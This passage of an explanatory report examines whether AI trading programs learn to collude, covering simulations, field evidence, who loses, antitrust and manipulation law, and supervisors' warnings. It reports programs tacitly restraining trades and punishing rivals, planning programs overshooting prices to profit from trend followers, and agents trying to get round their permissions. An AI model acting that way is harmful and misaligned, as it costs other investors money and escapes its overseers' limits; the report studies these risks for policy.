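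A model with a written plan to retaliate may not carry it out. Tran and Yu restored one of GPT-5.2's high-price sessions with the same price history and saved plan, which was to match a rival's price cut. With the original goal of maximising long-run profit, the model matched the cut in full. When they changed the goal to current profit, it lowered its price by only 40% as much as the rival, about what a firm with no interest in punishment would do.

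## Whether it happens in live markets

No published study appears to show AI traders colluding in a live market. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews research on trading programs that learn, and the evidence of collusion it cites comes from simulations. Collusion could still go unnoticed, because outsiders rarely know which orders come from such programs. But most financial firms do not yet let AI agents trade on their own.

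### What firms let AI do

The most detailed recent figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of these firms used AI. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

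| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

At most 9% of the firms expected agents to execute trades, even counting plans for the coming year. These figures cover only the firms that took part, and they count firms rather than trades. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems, so a few large firms could matter far more than the percentages suggest.

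JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2026, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Such a ban works only if agents stay within their limits. Ron Minsky, who co-leads technology at the trading firm Jane Street, described agents' attempts to get round their permissions as a serious security problem, as Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính* reports.

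A firm can let people decide what to buy and still use a learning program to decide how to buy it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2017 that JPMorgan was using a program called LOXM to execute clients' share orders, and in 2020 the Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden, a reinforcement-learning system for the same task. Firms may not count such software as AI agents in surveys. Koulouris and Campajola found punishment in the same problem these programs face, but there is no public evidence that the programs hold back for one another.

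In an interview with the Wharton School, where he and Goldstein work, Dou cited a reinforcement-learning system at the Nasdaq exchange as a sign that AI trading is spreading (Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*). The system, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2023, adjusts how long a certain type of order must wait before it can trade, but does not choose what to buy or sell. Dou also cited a 2024 US Senate staff report that found hedge funds were relying more on AI to inform or determine their trades.

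Firms around the world also report wider use of generative AI and agents than of reinforcement learning, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and they use AI mostly for internal work such as process automation. This matters because the evidence for punishment in trading comes from reinforcement learners, while Tran and Yu found no evidence of it among language models that were not instructed to punish.

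Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in 2026 that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly (The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*).

### NASDAQ dealers and German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence of restraint in a securities market comes from human dealers. In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Dealers on NASDAQ bought at one price, sold at a slightly higher one and kept the difference, known as the spread. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded NASDAQ shares. In 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths, which kept the spread at $0.25 or more. Quotes for similar shares on other US exchanges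 used all the eighths.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began quoting odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Dealers' costs could hardly have fallen that much overnight, so the drop suggests that the earlier spreads were wider than they would have been under competition.

But the dealers also communicated. The US Department of Justice sued 24 dealer firms in 1996, alleging that they had pressured dealers who broke the convention, including by telephone. NASDAQ quotes also carried the dealer's name, so everyone could see who had broken it. Anonymous trading programs can't pressure one another in this way or see which of them broke a convention.

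For pricing software, the closest evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used records of stations' price changes to study what happened after pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that abruptly changed how often they adjusted prices, by how much, and how quickly they reacted to rivals. To reduce the risk that stations with rising margins were more likely to adopt the software, they used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict each station's choice.

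Adopters with competitors nearby raised their margins by about 9% on average, while those without local competitors did not. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

If the software had only helped stations forecast demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The delay also fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, though Assad and colleagues could not inspect the algorithms or force a price cut to see how a rival would react. Petrol stations can also avoid undercutting each other fairly easily, because they have a few known rivals in fixed places that post their prices publicly.

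### The time it takes to learn

Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per trading day, 20 million rounds would take almost 80,000 years. At one round per second of US trading hours, settling would take between about 3 and 8,500 years. Shorter rounds help only if the program receives each trade's profit or loss just as quickly, as it does in the simulations, where the asset's value becomes public after every round.

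Other methods learn much faster. Koulouris and Campajola trained each pair of programs on 40,000 sales. A broker handling 200 similar orders a day would reach that number in 200 trading days, although its orders would vary far more than the nearly identical simulated sales.

Firms can also train a program before it trades. JPMorgan's LOXM reportedly learned from billions of past trades, some simulated. Such training shortens the time a program needs to learn in the live market, but does not guarantee that it will learn restraint. Recorded prices do not react to a program's orders, so it cannot learn from them that rivals would punish aggressive trading. It can learn this in a simulator where its rivals also learn, but real rivals may behave differently.

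*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested whether pricing programs that learned to keep prices high in training would still do so against unfamiliar rivals. The programs' collusion consistently broke down, and they set competitive prices. Limiting the strategies the programs could learn made collusion more robust, because they could no longer tailor their behaviour so closely to one rival.

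Restraint caused by over-pruning could carry over from simulator to market more easily. Two programs that had each given up aggressive orders after unlucky losses in training would both trade cautiously when they met, without recognising or responding to each other.

A firm could discover the mistake by trying larger orders, but it might need many trades to tell the gain from noise. In a plain Kyle market where the noise orders and the asset's value both have a standard deviation of 1, a trader who departs from the cartel order earns 12.5% more on average. If the firm compared average profits, it would need about 2,000 rounds with each order size before the difference reached two standard errors. That would take 20 days per order size for a firm that makes 100 such trades a day, but almost eight years for a firm that makes one a day.

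### Unlike rivals and new competitors

The simulations usually match a program with one or a few rivals that use the same learning method. A real market may have hundreds of traders with different data, goals and deadlines. But only traders with similar information about the same asset compete for the same profit, and a thinly traded option may have very few of them.

Dou and Goldstein say that similar algorithms help programs collude but are not necessary. They also list concentrated AI technology and control over data among the conditions that make collusion easier. In the UK survey, the three largest providers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the provider relationships that firms reported, which gives some reason to expect firms' programs to be similar. But two firms that rent the same language model can give it different data, instructions and limits on its orders.

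Similar models may also make similar mistakes. Aldridge points out that market rules can produce efficient outcomes even when traders act almost at random, as long as their errors are independent, and that the errors of programs trained on similar data may not be independent. But a shared error could either protect or hurt profits. Tran and Yu's smallest model followed a fixed rule that led to restraint in one market and ruinously large orders in another.

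New competitors are a bigger threat to restraint. Suppose λ = 1, the gap is 1, and a newcomer meets two traders who each place the cartel order of 1/4. The newcomer's best order is also 1/4, which earns it 0.0625 and halves the other two traders' profits. If they placed Nash orders instead, the newcomer could earn at most 0.028, so their restraint more than doubles the immediate reward for entering.

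A newcomer still needs information as good as the incumbents', and the cost of data or fast connections may keep it out. Programs with a price trigger would also respond to its orders by trading aggressively, as they would if one of their own cheated. But the newcomer would set off the trigger repeatedly, so the incumbents would have to either include it in the restraint or spend much of their time trading aggressively.

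### Changing conditions

The simulated market keeps the same rules and the same distribution of values for billions of rounds. In a live market, volatility changes, firms replace their programs and exchanges change their rules. A program that learns slowly may still be acting on conditions that no longer exist.

The Q-learners of Dou and colleagues give each new result a weight of 1%, so an entry in their table loses half of its old content after 69 updates. The table has 3,100 rows. If a program visited them equally often, the entries for its preferred orders would take about 214,000 rounds to lose half of their old content. That would be nine trading days at one round per second, or more than 800 years at one round per day.

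A higher forgetting rate would speed up adaptation but seems to make restraint less likely. Firms could instead retrain their programs regularly on recent data, or measure prices and orders relative to current volatility so that what the programs learned earlier still applies. But where restraint depends on punishment, a retrained program must still respond in a way that matches what its rivals' programs have learned. If each firm updates on its own schedule, the pattern may have to form again after every update.

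### Hidden identities

Most exchanges hide who placed an order. The programs in Dou and colleagues' study could coordinate without that information by reacting to unusual prices, but only when random trading by others was small compared with the programs' own orders.

Anonymity also spreads the punishment over everyone who trades on the same side, including traders who held back. A firm with a new program could therefore set off a price war without its rivals learning who was responsible.

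In some markets, traders know more about one another. Bond dealers often know whom they are trading with, as the dealers in Carlin and colleagues' model do. Some exchanges that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, show even more. On Ethereum, as Aldridge describes, pending trades can wait in a public pool until a specialist company arranges them into a block, which happens every 12 seconds. A public formula then sets the price of each trade, and the ledger records the account that made it. Because trading programs and researchers could both observe the programs' orders directly, these exchanges are a promising place to look for restraint. However, others can trade ahead of a visible order, which gives large traders a reason to hide theirs.

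### Brown's objection

The finance writer Aaron Brown thinks the simulations do not show collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he counts 322 variants of the word "collusion" in Dou and colleagues' 44-page paper. He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing. But according to the paper's abstract, the programs had no agreement, communication or intent.

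A few days earlier, Goldstein had defended a broader use of the word in an interview for *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025). He and Dou explained that regulators have looked for communication because they believed people could not keep prices fixed without it. Goldstein thinks this is the wrong test for algorithms, since the programs reached a similar result with no way to communicate and no instruction to collude.

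This dispute is partly about vocabulary. Economists already use "tacit collusion" for restraint without an agreement, though Dou and colleagues stretch the term to cases in which nobody punishes a trader for abandoning that restraint.

The stronger claim in the title of Brown's column is that the paper describes how markets normally work. Holding back is normal for any trader whose orders move the price. Kyle's lone trader leaves half the gap between price and value untouched, even though it has no rival to protect. But the Nash outcome already includes this caution, and Dou and colleagues count only profit above that outcome. In their quiet market, the programs also returned to Nash orders once they could no longer see the last price. A trader concerned only with its own price impact in the current round would not need that price.

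Brown's case is stronger in noisy markets, where the programs hold back because of learning errors. "They just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal," Dou said in the same interview. Each would trade too cautiously even if its rival would not punish a larger order. Calling this collusion describes its effect on profits more than how the programs behave towards each other.

### Telling restraint from caution

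Small orders alone cannot show that traders in a live market are coordinating. When λ = 1, two traders in a cartel together order half the gap, the same amount as one informed trader with no rivals. Someone who saw only prices and total volume could not tell the two cases apart. A researcher would need records that link orders to traders and a way to see how each trader reacts when something changes.

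One useful event would be a long technical failure that forces one of two informed traders out of the market. The table shows what should happen to their combined order, as a share of the gap, if λ stays at 1 and the remaining trader has had time to adjust.

| How the two traders behaved | Combined order before | Order of the remaining trader |
|---|---|---|
| They competed | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| They acted as a cartel | 1/2 | 1/2 |
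| Each followed a fixed rule of ordering 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

When one of two traders fails for a long period, the combined order falls by a quarter if the traders had been competing, stays the same if they had been acting as a cartel, and halves if they had been following a fixed rule. A short failure would be less informative, because a program that does not know its rival has gone may continue as before.

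Orders unrelated to an asset's value offer a more direct test for punishment. Suppose an index fund has to buy a share and pushes up its price while informed traders are also buying. A trader who cares only about price impact would buy less of that share, because less profit is left in it, but should not change its orders in the next, unrelated opportunity. Programs with a price trigger would trade more aggressively in that next opportunity and return to normal after a few rounds. Their reaction should be about the same size after a large purchase by the fund as after a moderate one, if both were big enough to trigger it.

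Price impact often changes after a large order, so a researcher would have to re-estimate it for each opportunity. The researcher could also compare assets traded by one learning program with assets traded by several, as Assad and colleagues did with petrol stations. If the aggressive reaction appeared only where several programs were active, ordinary caution would be a poor explanation.

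## Who loses, and whether the law reaches it

Every gain in the simulated market is someone else's loss, so we can work out who loses money when the programs hold back. In the quiet market of Dou and colleagues, each of the two programs made about 54 per round, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. If the programs had competed (the Nash outcome), they would have made about 49 each, so restraint accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

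When the programs hold back, these investors trade less but lose more. With λ = 1 and a gap of 1 again, if two informed traders compete, the investors sell them 2/3 of a unit at 1/3 below its value and lose 0.222. If the traders act as a cartel, the investors sell only 1/2 of a unit, but at 1/2 below its value, and lose 0.25.

Noise traders share the losses when their orders are larger. The table shows average profits per round at ξ = 500.

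| Size of noise orders (σu) | Both programs together | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 108 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 108 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 109 | 16 | −125 |

Dou and colleagues write that at σu = 100 the programs profit at the expense of both groups. This is true of their total profit, but not of the extra profit they make by trading with restraint. Noise traders lose an average of λσu² per round because their own orders move the price against them, whatever the informed traders order. With λ at 0.002, this loss is 20 and 125, as in the table. Since λ hardly changes in this market, the extra profit comes entirely from the investors who ignore news. In the noisiest market, these investors still profit, but less than they would if the programs competed.

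In Kyle's original market, noise traders lose the money instead, because λ rises by about 6% when two informed traders act as a cartel. Dou and colleagues give a run with ξ = 5 and σu = 2 as an example of noise traders bearing the loss, about 1.08 per round. But their pricing formula puts λ at 0.2 in that run, so noise traders should lose only about 0.8, and the investors who ignore news should lose the rest.

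In a real market, the investors who ignore news could be private investors who trade on price patterns, or pension funds and insurers that buy options as a hedge and hold them until they expire. Each would lose a little on every trade and have no easy way to notice the loss.

### Less accurate prices

Dou and colleagues measure the effect on the market in three ways. Price informativeness is the variance of the informed traders' total order divided by the variance of the noise traders' order. Mispricing is the distance between an asset's value and its average price at that value. Liquidity is 1 divided by the change in the market maker's inventory for each extra unit that noise traders order, so a smaller change means higher liquidity.

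In their simulations, when traders hold back more, prices are less informative, liquidity is lower and mispricing is greater, whether the restraint comes from punishment or learning errors. The table uses the benchmark formulas to give a rough idea of the size of these effects for two traders and a fixed λ, with each Nash value set to 100.

| Outcome | Profit | Price informativeness | Mispricing |
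|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Orders halfway between Nash and cartel | 109 | 77 | 125 |
| Cartel | 112.5 | 56 | 150 |

Prices can therefore become much less accurate while the traders gain fairly little. The difference grows with the number of traders. With ten, mispricing is five and a half times as high in the cartel outcome as in the Nash outcome.

The cost of trading in the quiet market is almost the same at the cartel outcome as at the Nash outcome, even though liquidity, by the pricing formula, is half as high. In both cases, the investors who ignore news absorb almost all of the noise trading, so the market maker's inventory changes by less than a millionth of a unit per unit of noise trading.

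The cleanest evidence for these effects comes from Dou and colleagues' experiment with more patient programs. As patience increased in the quiet market, informativeness and liquidity fell and mispricing rose, but patience made little difference in the noisy market. Dou and colleagues also found that adding programs made prices more informative relative to the cartel benchmark, but part of that rise would occur even if the profit index didn't change. If the index stayed at 0.75, informativeness would still rise from 1.36 times the cartel level with two programs to 1.96 times with nine.

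Dou and colleagues point out in an earlier draft that punishment depends on informative prices, yet the restraint it supports makes prices less informative. In a quiet market, however, anyone who knows the programs' habits can still recover nearly all the information from the price. If two programs' buying always closes half the gap between price and value, an observer can double the price movement to find the value. Restraint then mainly hurts people who take the price at face value.

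### Effects outside the market

Many people rely on prices without trading against these firms. Suppose a company's shares last traded at $100, good news has since raised their value to $110, and the company now issues new shares to raise $100 million. If two informed traders compete, the price reaches about $106.67, and the company must issue 937,500 shares. If they act as a cartel, the price reaches only $105, and the company must issue about 952,000. Ignoring dilution, existing shareholders lose about $1.6 million more to the buyers of the new shares under the cartel.

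Inaccurate prices can also lead managers and lenders to make worse decisions. Managers may postpone a good investment because a low share price suggests that investors doubt it, and lenders may charge more to a company that looks weaker than it is. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang found in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* (2007) that companies' investment follows their share price more closely when the price appears to contain more private information. This suggests that managers learn from prices, but it does not show how much companies would lose if a few traders traded less on what they knew.

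The harm depends on how long the price stays wrong, which in the simulations is only one round. If a round is the last hour before an option expires, few companies will make an investment decision in that time. Restraint over weeks or months would do more harm, but there is much less evidence that learning programs could sustain it.

Restraint could also make prices more accurate indirectly, because firms that earn more from a good forecast have a stronger reason to pay for research. The simulations leave this out because every program receives the value for free.

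### Programs that plan ahead

A second project by Dou, Goldstein and Ji studies trading programs that plan ahead as well as react to the last price. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a planning component that lets the programs anticipate how today's trades will affect later opportunities. Goldstein lists the underlying paper as a 2025 working paper, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026.

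The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. When an asset's value rises, the planning programs buy together and push the price above the new value. The trend followers buy too, and the programs then sell until the price returns to the asset's value. The programs profit at the trend followers' expense. When the value falls, the programs can do the same in the other direction.

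Here the programs first trade too much and the price overshoots, which is almost the opposite of restraint. The harm is also different, because larger price swings make the market less stable for everyone.

According to the abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), this kind of coordination faces two obstacles. Once the price is far from the asset's value, each program has an incentive to sell before the others do. If the price never gets that far, the programs have little to withhold from one that did not cooperate. The programs overcame both without communicating, by using a more complicated form of price trigger. They destabilised prices when trend following was strong.

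Prices can overshoot in this way without coordination. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that rational speculators acting alone may buy ahead of trend followers and push the price too high. The finding about coordination therefore depends on the comparison with a competitive benchmark. Goldstein reports that the planning programs behaved differently from that benchmark and from programs that could not plan.

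Goldstein also argues that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because programs have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. Even if a program behaves the same way in both places, it may get different results, because real markets have different rivals, rules and trend followers.

### What antitrust law prohibits

Antitrust law in the US and the EU does not prohibit high profits as such. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and courts read all three words as requiring an agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms, and also "concerted practices". The European Court of Justice uses this term for conduct in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation,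 even if they never reach a full agreement.

No court appears to have ruled on trading programs that learned on their own to trade less aggressively. The table shows how existing law would most likely apply.

| Case | Section 1 | Article 101 | Market manipulation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms agree to trade less and program their systems to do it | Applies, unless securities law displaces it | Applies | Apply only if the firms also mislead others or distort the price |
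| Rivals use one vendor's model | Applies if they agreed to coordinate through it | Applies if they knew of the coordination and went along | Probably do not apply |
| Separate programs learn to punish one another | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Probably do not apply |
| Separate programs share a learning error | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably do not apply |

An agreement to fix prices is still illegal when software carries it out. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and then used pricing software to keep to them.

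Two funds that agree to halve their purchases are a buyers' cartel, and the Sherman Act protects sellers from such cartels just as it protects buyers from cartels of sellers. In 1994 the US Department of Justice sued two investment firms, Steinhardt Management and Caxton, accusing them of coordinating their trades to restrict the supply of a particular Treasury note, and both firms settled.

### When rivals share a vendor

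In their earlier draft, Dou and colleagues compared traders whose systems share a foundation model, and therefore its errors, to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier or customer (the hub). But US courts generally require an agreement among the competitors themselves, and two firms do not make such an agreement by independently renting the same model.

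Competitors can reach such an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that distributors who went along, knowing that the plan depended on the others taking part, had joined a conspiracy. By the same reasoning, if a vendor told trading firms that its model would raise their profits as long as they all used it, the firms that signed up could be joining a conspiracy with each other.

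Two recent US disputes show how much the vendor's use of data matters. The Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords shared confidential rent data with it and that its software used the data to recommend rents to competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' current confidential data to set rents. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations.

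A vendor that trains one trading model on all its clients' current orders would resemble RealPage more closely. A vendor that sells every client the same fixed model and learns nothing from their trading would resemble Cendyn more closely, even if the model happened to trade with restraint.

EU law places more weight on what the firms knew. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. The European Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. In *VM Remonts*, decided the same year, the Court held that a firm can be liable for an outside supplier's coordination with competitors if the firm could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted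 the risk. A fund that learned its vendor tuned a model for all clients' joint profit would therefore be safer if it objected or stopped using the model.

California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing a business to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It still does not prohibit two firms from independently choosing the same software, and applying the law to orders on a national securities exchange would raise difficult questions about federal law.

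### When separate programs hold back

The US Supreme Court has described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". A firm may watch its competitors and adjust to what it expects them to do. By that standard, two funds whose programs have learned to punish aggressive trading have not broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as long as the funds reached no understanding with each other.

Lawyers could try to find evidence of that understanding in the prices themselves. In the early 1990s, the Department of Justice accused airlines of negotiating fares by announcing future price changes through a shared database and withdrawing them if competitors did not follow. But the airlines could change those announcements before anyone bought a ticket. An order in a Kyle market is an anonymous trade that can lose money, so it would be hard to show that a firm meant it as a message.

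Under EU law, firms may likewise adapt intelligently to their competitors' behaviour. A concerted practice normally involves direct or indirect contact. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove such a practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. In a noisy market, the firms could point to over-pruning as another explanation.

An agreement would be hard to prove even if the firms did communicate. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in US federal courts must allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand documents from the defendants, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Investors who suspected collusion only from prices might never get to examine the programs.

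A shared learning error is further from an agreement than mutual punishment is, because neither program responds to the other and each firm would earn more if it corrected its own program. The investors on the other side of the trades lose just as much in both cases.

### Market manipulation

Rules against manipulation don't fit traders who hold back, because manipulation usually means trading that gives a false impression or pushes the price to an artificial level. A trader who buys less than it could has done neither in the ordinary sense. If it were manipulation to buy only enough to close part of the gap between the price and the asset's value, the lone informed trader in Kyle's model would be manipulating the market too. When programs punish one another, their larger orders even bring the price closer to the asset's value.

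The planning programs are a better fit, because they push prices past the asset's value and profit from investors who follow. But the main US rules depend on the trader's state of mind. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of trades that raises or lowers a price "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. The general anti-fraud rule requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, at least recklessness.

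Prosecutors can prove such intent when a person designed the strategy. Michael Coscia was convicted in 2015 of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. The programmer who built his software testified that Coscia wanted it to act like a decoy. If a learning program discovers a similar strategy by itself, there is no such instruction to use as evidence. But a court might call the firm reckless if it kept the program running after its own tests had shown what the program was doing.

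The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. It covers trades that secure, or are likely to secure, a price at an abnormal or artificial level, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A firm could therefore break the rule through its planning program's effect on prices, even if nobody at the firm intended it. Criminal penalties still generally require intent.

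### Credit Suisse v. Billing

US securities law can also block an antitrust claim that would otherwise succeed. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring to make buyers of newly issued shares pay extra, for instance by making them promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because it found antitrust law "clearly incompatible" with securities law in that setting.

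The Court considered whether securities regulators had authority over the conduct, whether they used it, whether securities and antitrust law might set conflicting standards, and whether the conduct was central to the market that securities law regulates. It worried that judges and juries in antitrust cases would mistake permitted cooperation between banks for prohibited cooperation, and that banks would then avoid both.

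An agreement between two funds to buy fewer shares might or might not fall under this ruling. The Securities and Exchange Commission clearly has authority over trading in listed shares, but no securities rule encourages funds to coordinate this way, so the risk of conflict seems smaller. However, in the older case of *Finnegan v. Campeau* (1990), a federal appeals court dismissed a shareholder's antitrust claim that two rival bidders for a department store company had agreed to stop bidding against each other. The court dismissed it because securities law already regulated joint takeover bids and required bidders to disclose them.

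Dou and colleagues note that Section 1 applies to financial markets and that the Department of Justice and the Commission can both act against the same conduct. After *Billing*, this is less certain for shares and share options than for currencies or commodity futures. In 2015, for example, several large banks pleaded guilty to antitrust charges after their traders had coordinated currency trading in online chat rooms. EU law has no equivalent of the *Billing* rule, and the European Commission has fined banks for coordinating bond trades.

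### Whether the law should change

Goldstein objects that a rule based on communication would miss programs that collude silently. But courts have another reason for the rule. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a firm that considers its competitors' likely reactions is behaving rationally, and that a court could not sensibly order it to stop. Stephen Breyer, who later wrote the *Billing* opinion, made the same point as an appeals judge in 1988, writing that courts allow such behaviour because they have almost no workable way to forbid it, not because it is desirable. The difficulty is at least as great in trading. A court would have to order a fund to buy more of an asset than it wants. To work out how much more, the court would need to know λ, how many informed traders there were, and what each of them knew.

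The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a way around this in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward competitors for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Courts look for communication because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, but investigators could inspect a program's strategy by reading its code or by feeding it different market conditions and observing how it responds. Harrington therefore suggests that the law prohibit certain pricing algorithms outright, whether or not the firms communicated. Researchers would first have to establish which features of an algorithm lead to collusion and weigh their harm against their benefits.

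Applied to trading, Harrington's second method would resemble the forced-deviation tests of Tran and Yu, which could distinguish two pairs of pricing agents with nearly identical price records. It is hard to decide which responses to prohibit. A program that trades more aggressively after an unusual price may be punishing a rival, but it may also be responding to signs that other traders have become more active or that the price will keep moving. A program's behaviour could also depend on its rivals, so it might pass a test alone and still collude later.

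The European Commission has so far kept the existing rule and clarified who is liable for a program's actions. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm much like an employee under the firm's direction, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software, including when the software carries out an agreement with a competitor. However, the guidelines do not treat independent learning as an agreement.

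Harrington's definition of collusion would cover programs that learn to punish one another, but not programs that share a learning error, because those programs don't reward or punish one another. Prohibiting the error would mean penalising a firm for trading too cautiously at its own expense.

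## What supervisors propose, and how well it could work

Financial supervisors can set conditions on trading systems before anyone breaks a law. Some supervisors have warned that these systems could collude, but their practical work so far has focused mostly on herding, in which similar systems buy or sell at the same time.

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for system-wide threats to UK finance, discussed both. He described two imaginary trading programs. "Val" estimates what assets are worth, and if most money followed programs like it, a shock could make them all sell together. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do, and could learn to hold back alongside similar programs or to make a shock worse and profit from it. On collusion, Hall relied on simulations by Dou and colleagues and stressed their finding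 that restraint makes prices less informative and markets less liquid. He was describing possible future systems, not anything he saw in the market at the time.

A year later, the committee warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that advanced models might "facilitate collusion" and that firms might take increasingly similar positions. Hall again named collusion as a risk in November 2026, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). That month, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed both herding and collusion among the dangers of AI in trading, CNA reported in *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

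In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised only the risk of herding, warning that AI agents could make prices swing more in a crisis if they responded alike to the same triggers. The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which features of an agent lead to herding.

The committee's November 2026 assessment considered agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It judged that critical financial functions still made limited use of agents and called for stronger safeguards as agents became more independent. The committee also wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control groups of interacting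 agents.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter counts 12 practices, in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. A firm can follow such practices on its own, but restraint depends on how several firms' programs respond to one another, and it can arise even if each program works as its owner intended.

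Breeden also questioned whether existing rules are enough, since they were not written for autonomous agents. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a possible shift in the Bank's position, as it had said for years that existing rules were sufficient.

### Why herding is a different problem

In the Kyle market, a trader earns more by ordering more when its rival orders less. Herding occurs where each trader instead does best by copying the others.

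Suppose two investors each own half of a fund that holds $100 of bonds. Investors who leave today can take out $50 each, as long as the fund can raise the money. Selling bonds quickly raises only 80 cents per dollar of bonds, while bonds the fund keeps earn 2% by the end of the period.

| Investor 1's choice | Investor 1 receives if investor 2 stays | Investor 1 receives if investor 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
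| Stay | $51.00 | $38.25 |
| Leave | $50.00 | $40.00 |

If one investor leaves, the fund has to sell $62.50 of bonds to pay out $50, and the other investor bears the whole loss. If both leave, the fund sells everything for $80. Both do best if neither leaves, and neither needs a threat of punishment to stay, because an investor who leaves while the other stays earns less than it would by staying. But an investor who expects the other to leave does better by leaving too.

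Simple learning programs might not reach the better outcome. Staying pays more only if the other investor stays at least 64% of the time. A program whose rival chooses at random at first would earn more on average by leaving, so both programs could learn to leave. This follows from the payoffs in the example, not from an experiment.

In *Payoff Complementarities and Financial Fragility*, Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010) found evidence of this incentive among human investors. When funds performed poorly, investors withdrew more money from those whose assets were hard to sell.

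Funds can remove the incentive to leave by charging investors who do so for the cost of the sale. In the example, an investor who leaves would receive $40 whatever the other investor does, and one who stays would receive $51. Jin, Kacperczyk, Kahraman and colleagues (2022) found in *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-End Mutual Funds* that funds able to adjust their prices this way lost less money to withdrawals in stressed markets. The charge would not stop two informed traders from holding back to protect their profits.

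### Matching remedies to causes

The table shows the likely effect of each remedy, based on the simulations and the algebra of the Kyle market. As far as is publicly known, no supervisor has tried these remedies against restraint among learning programs in a live market.

| Remedy | Punishment through prices | Over-pruning | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|
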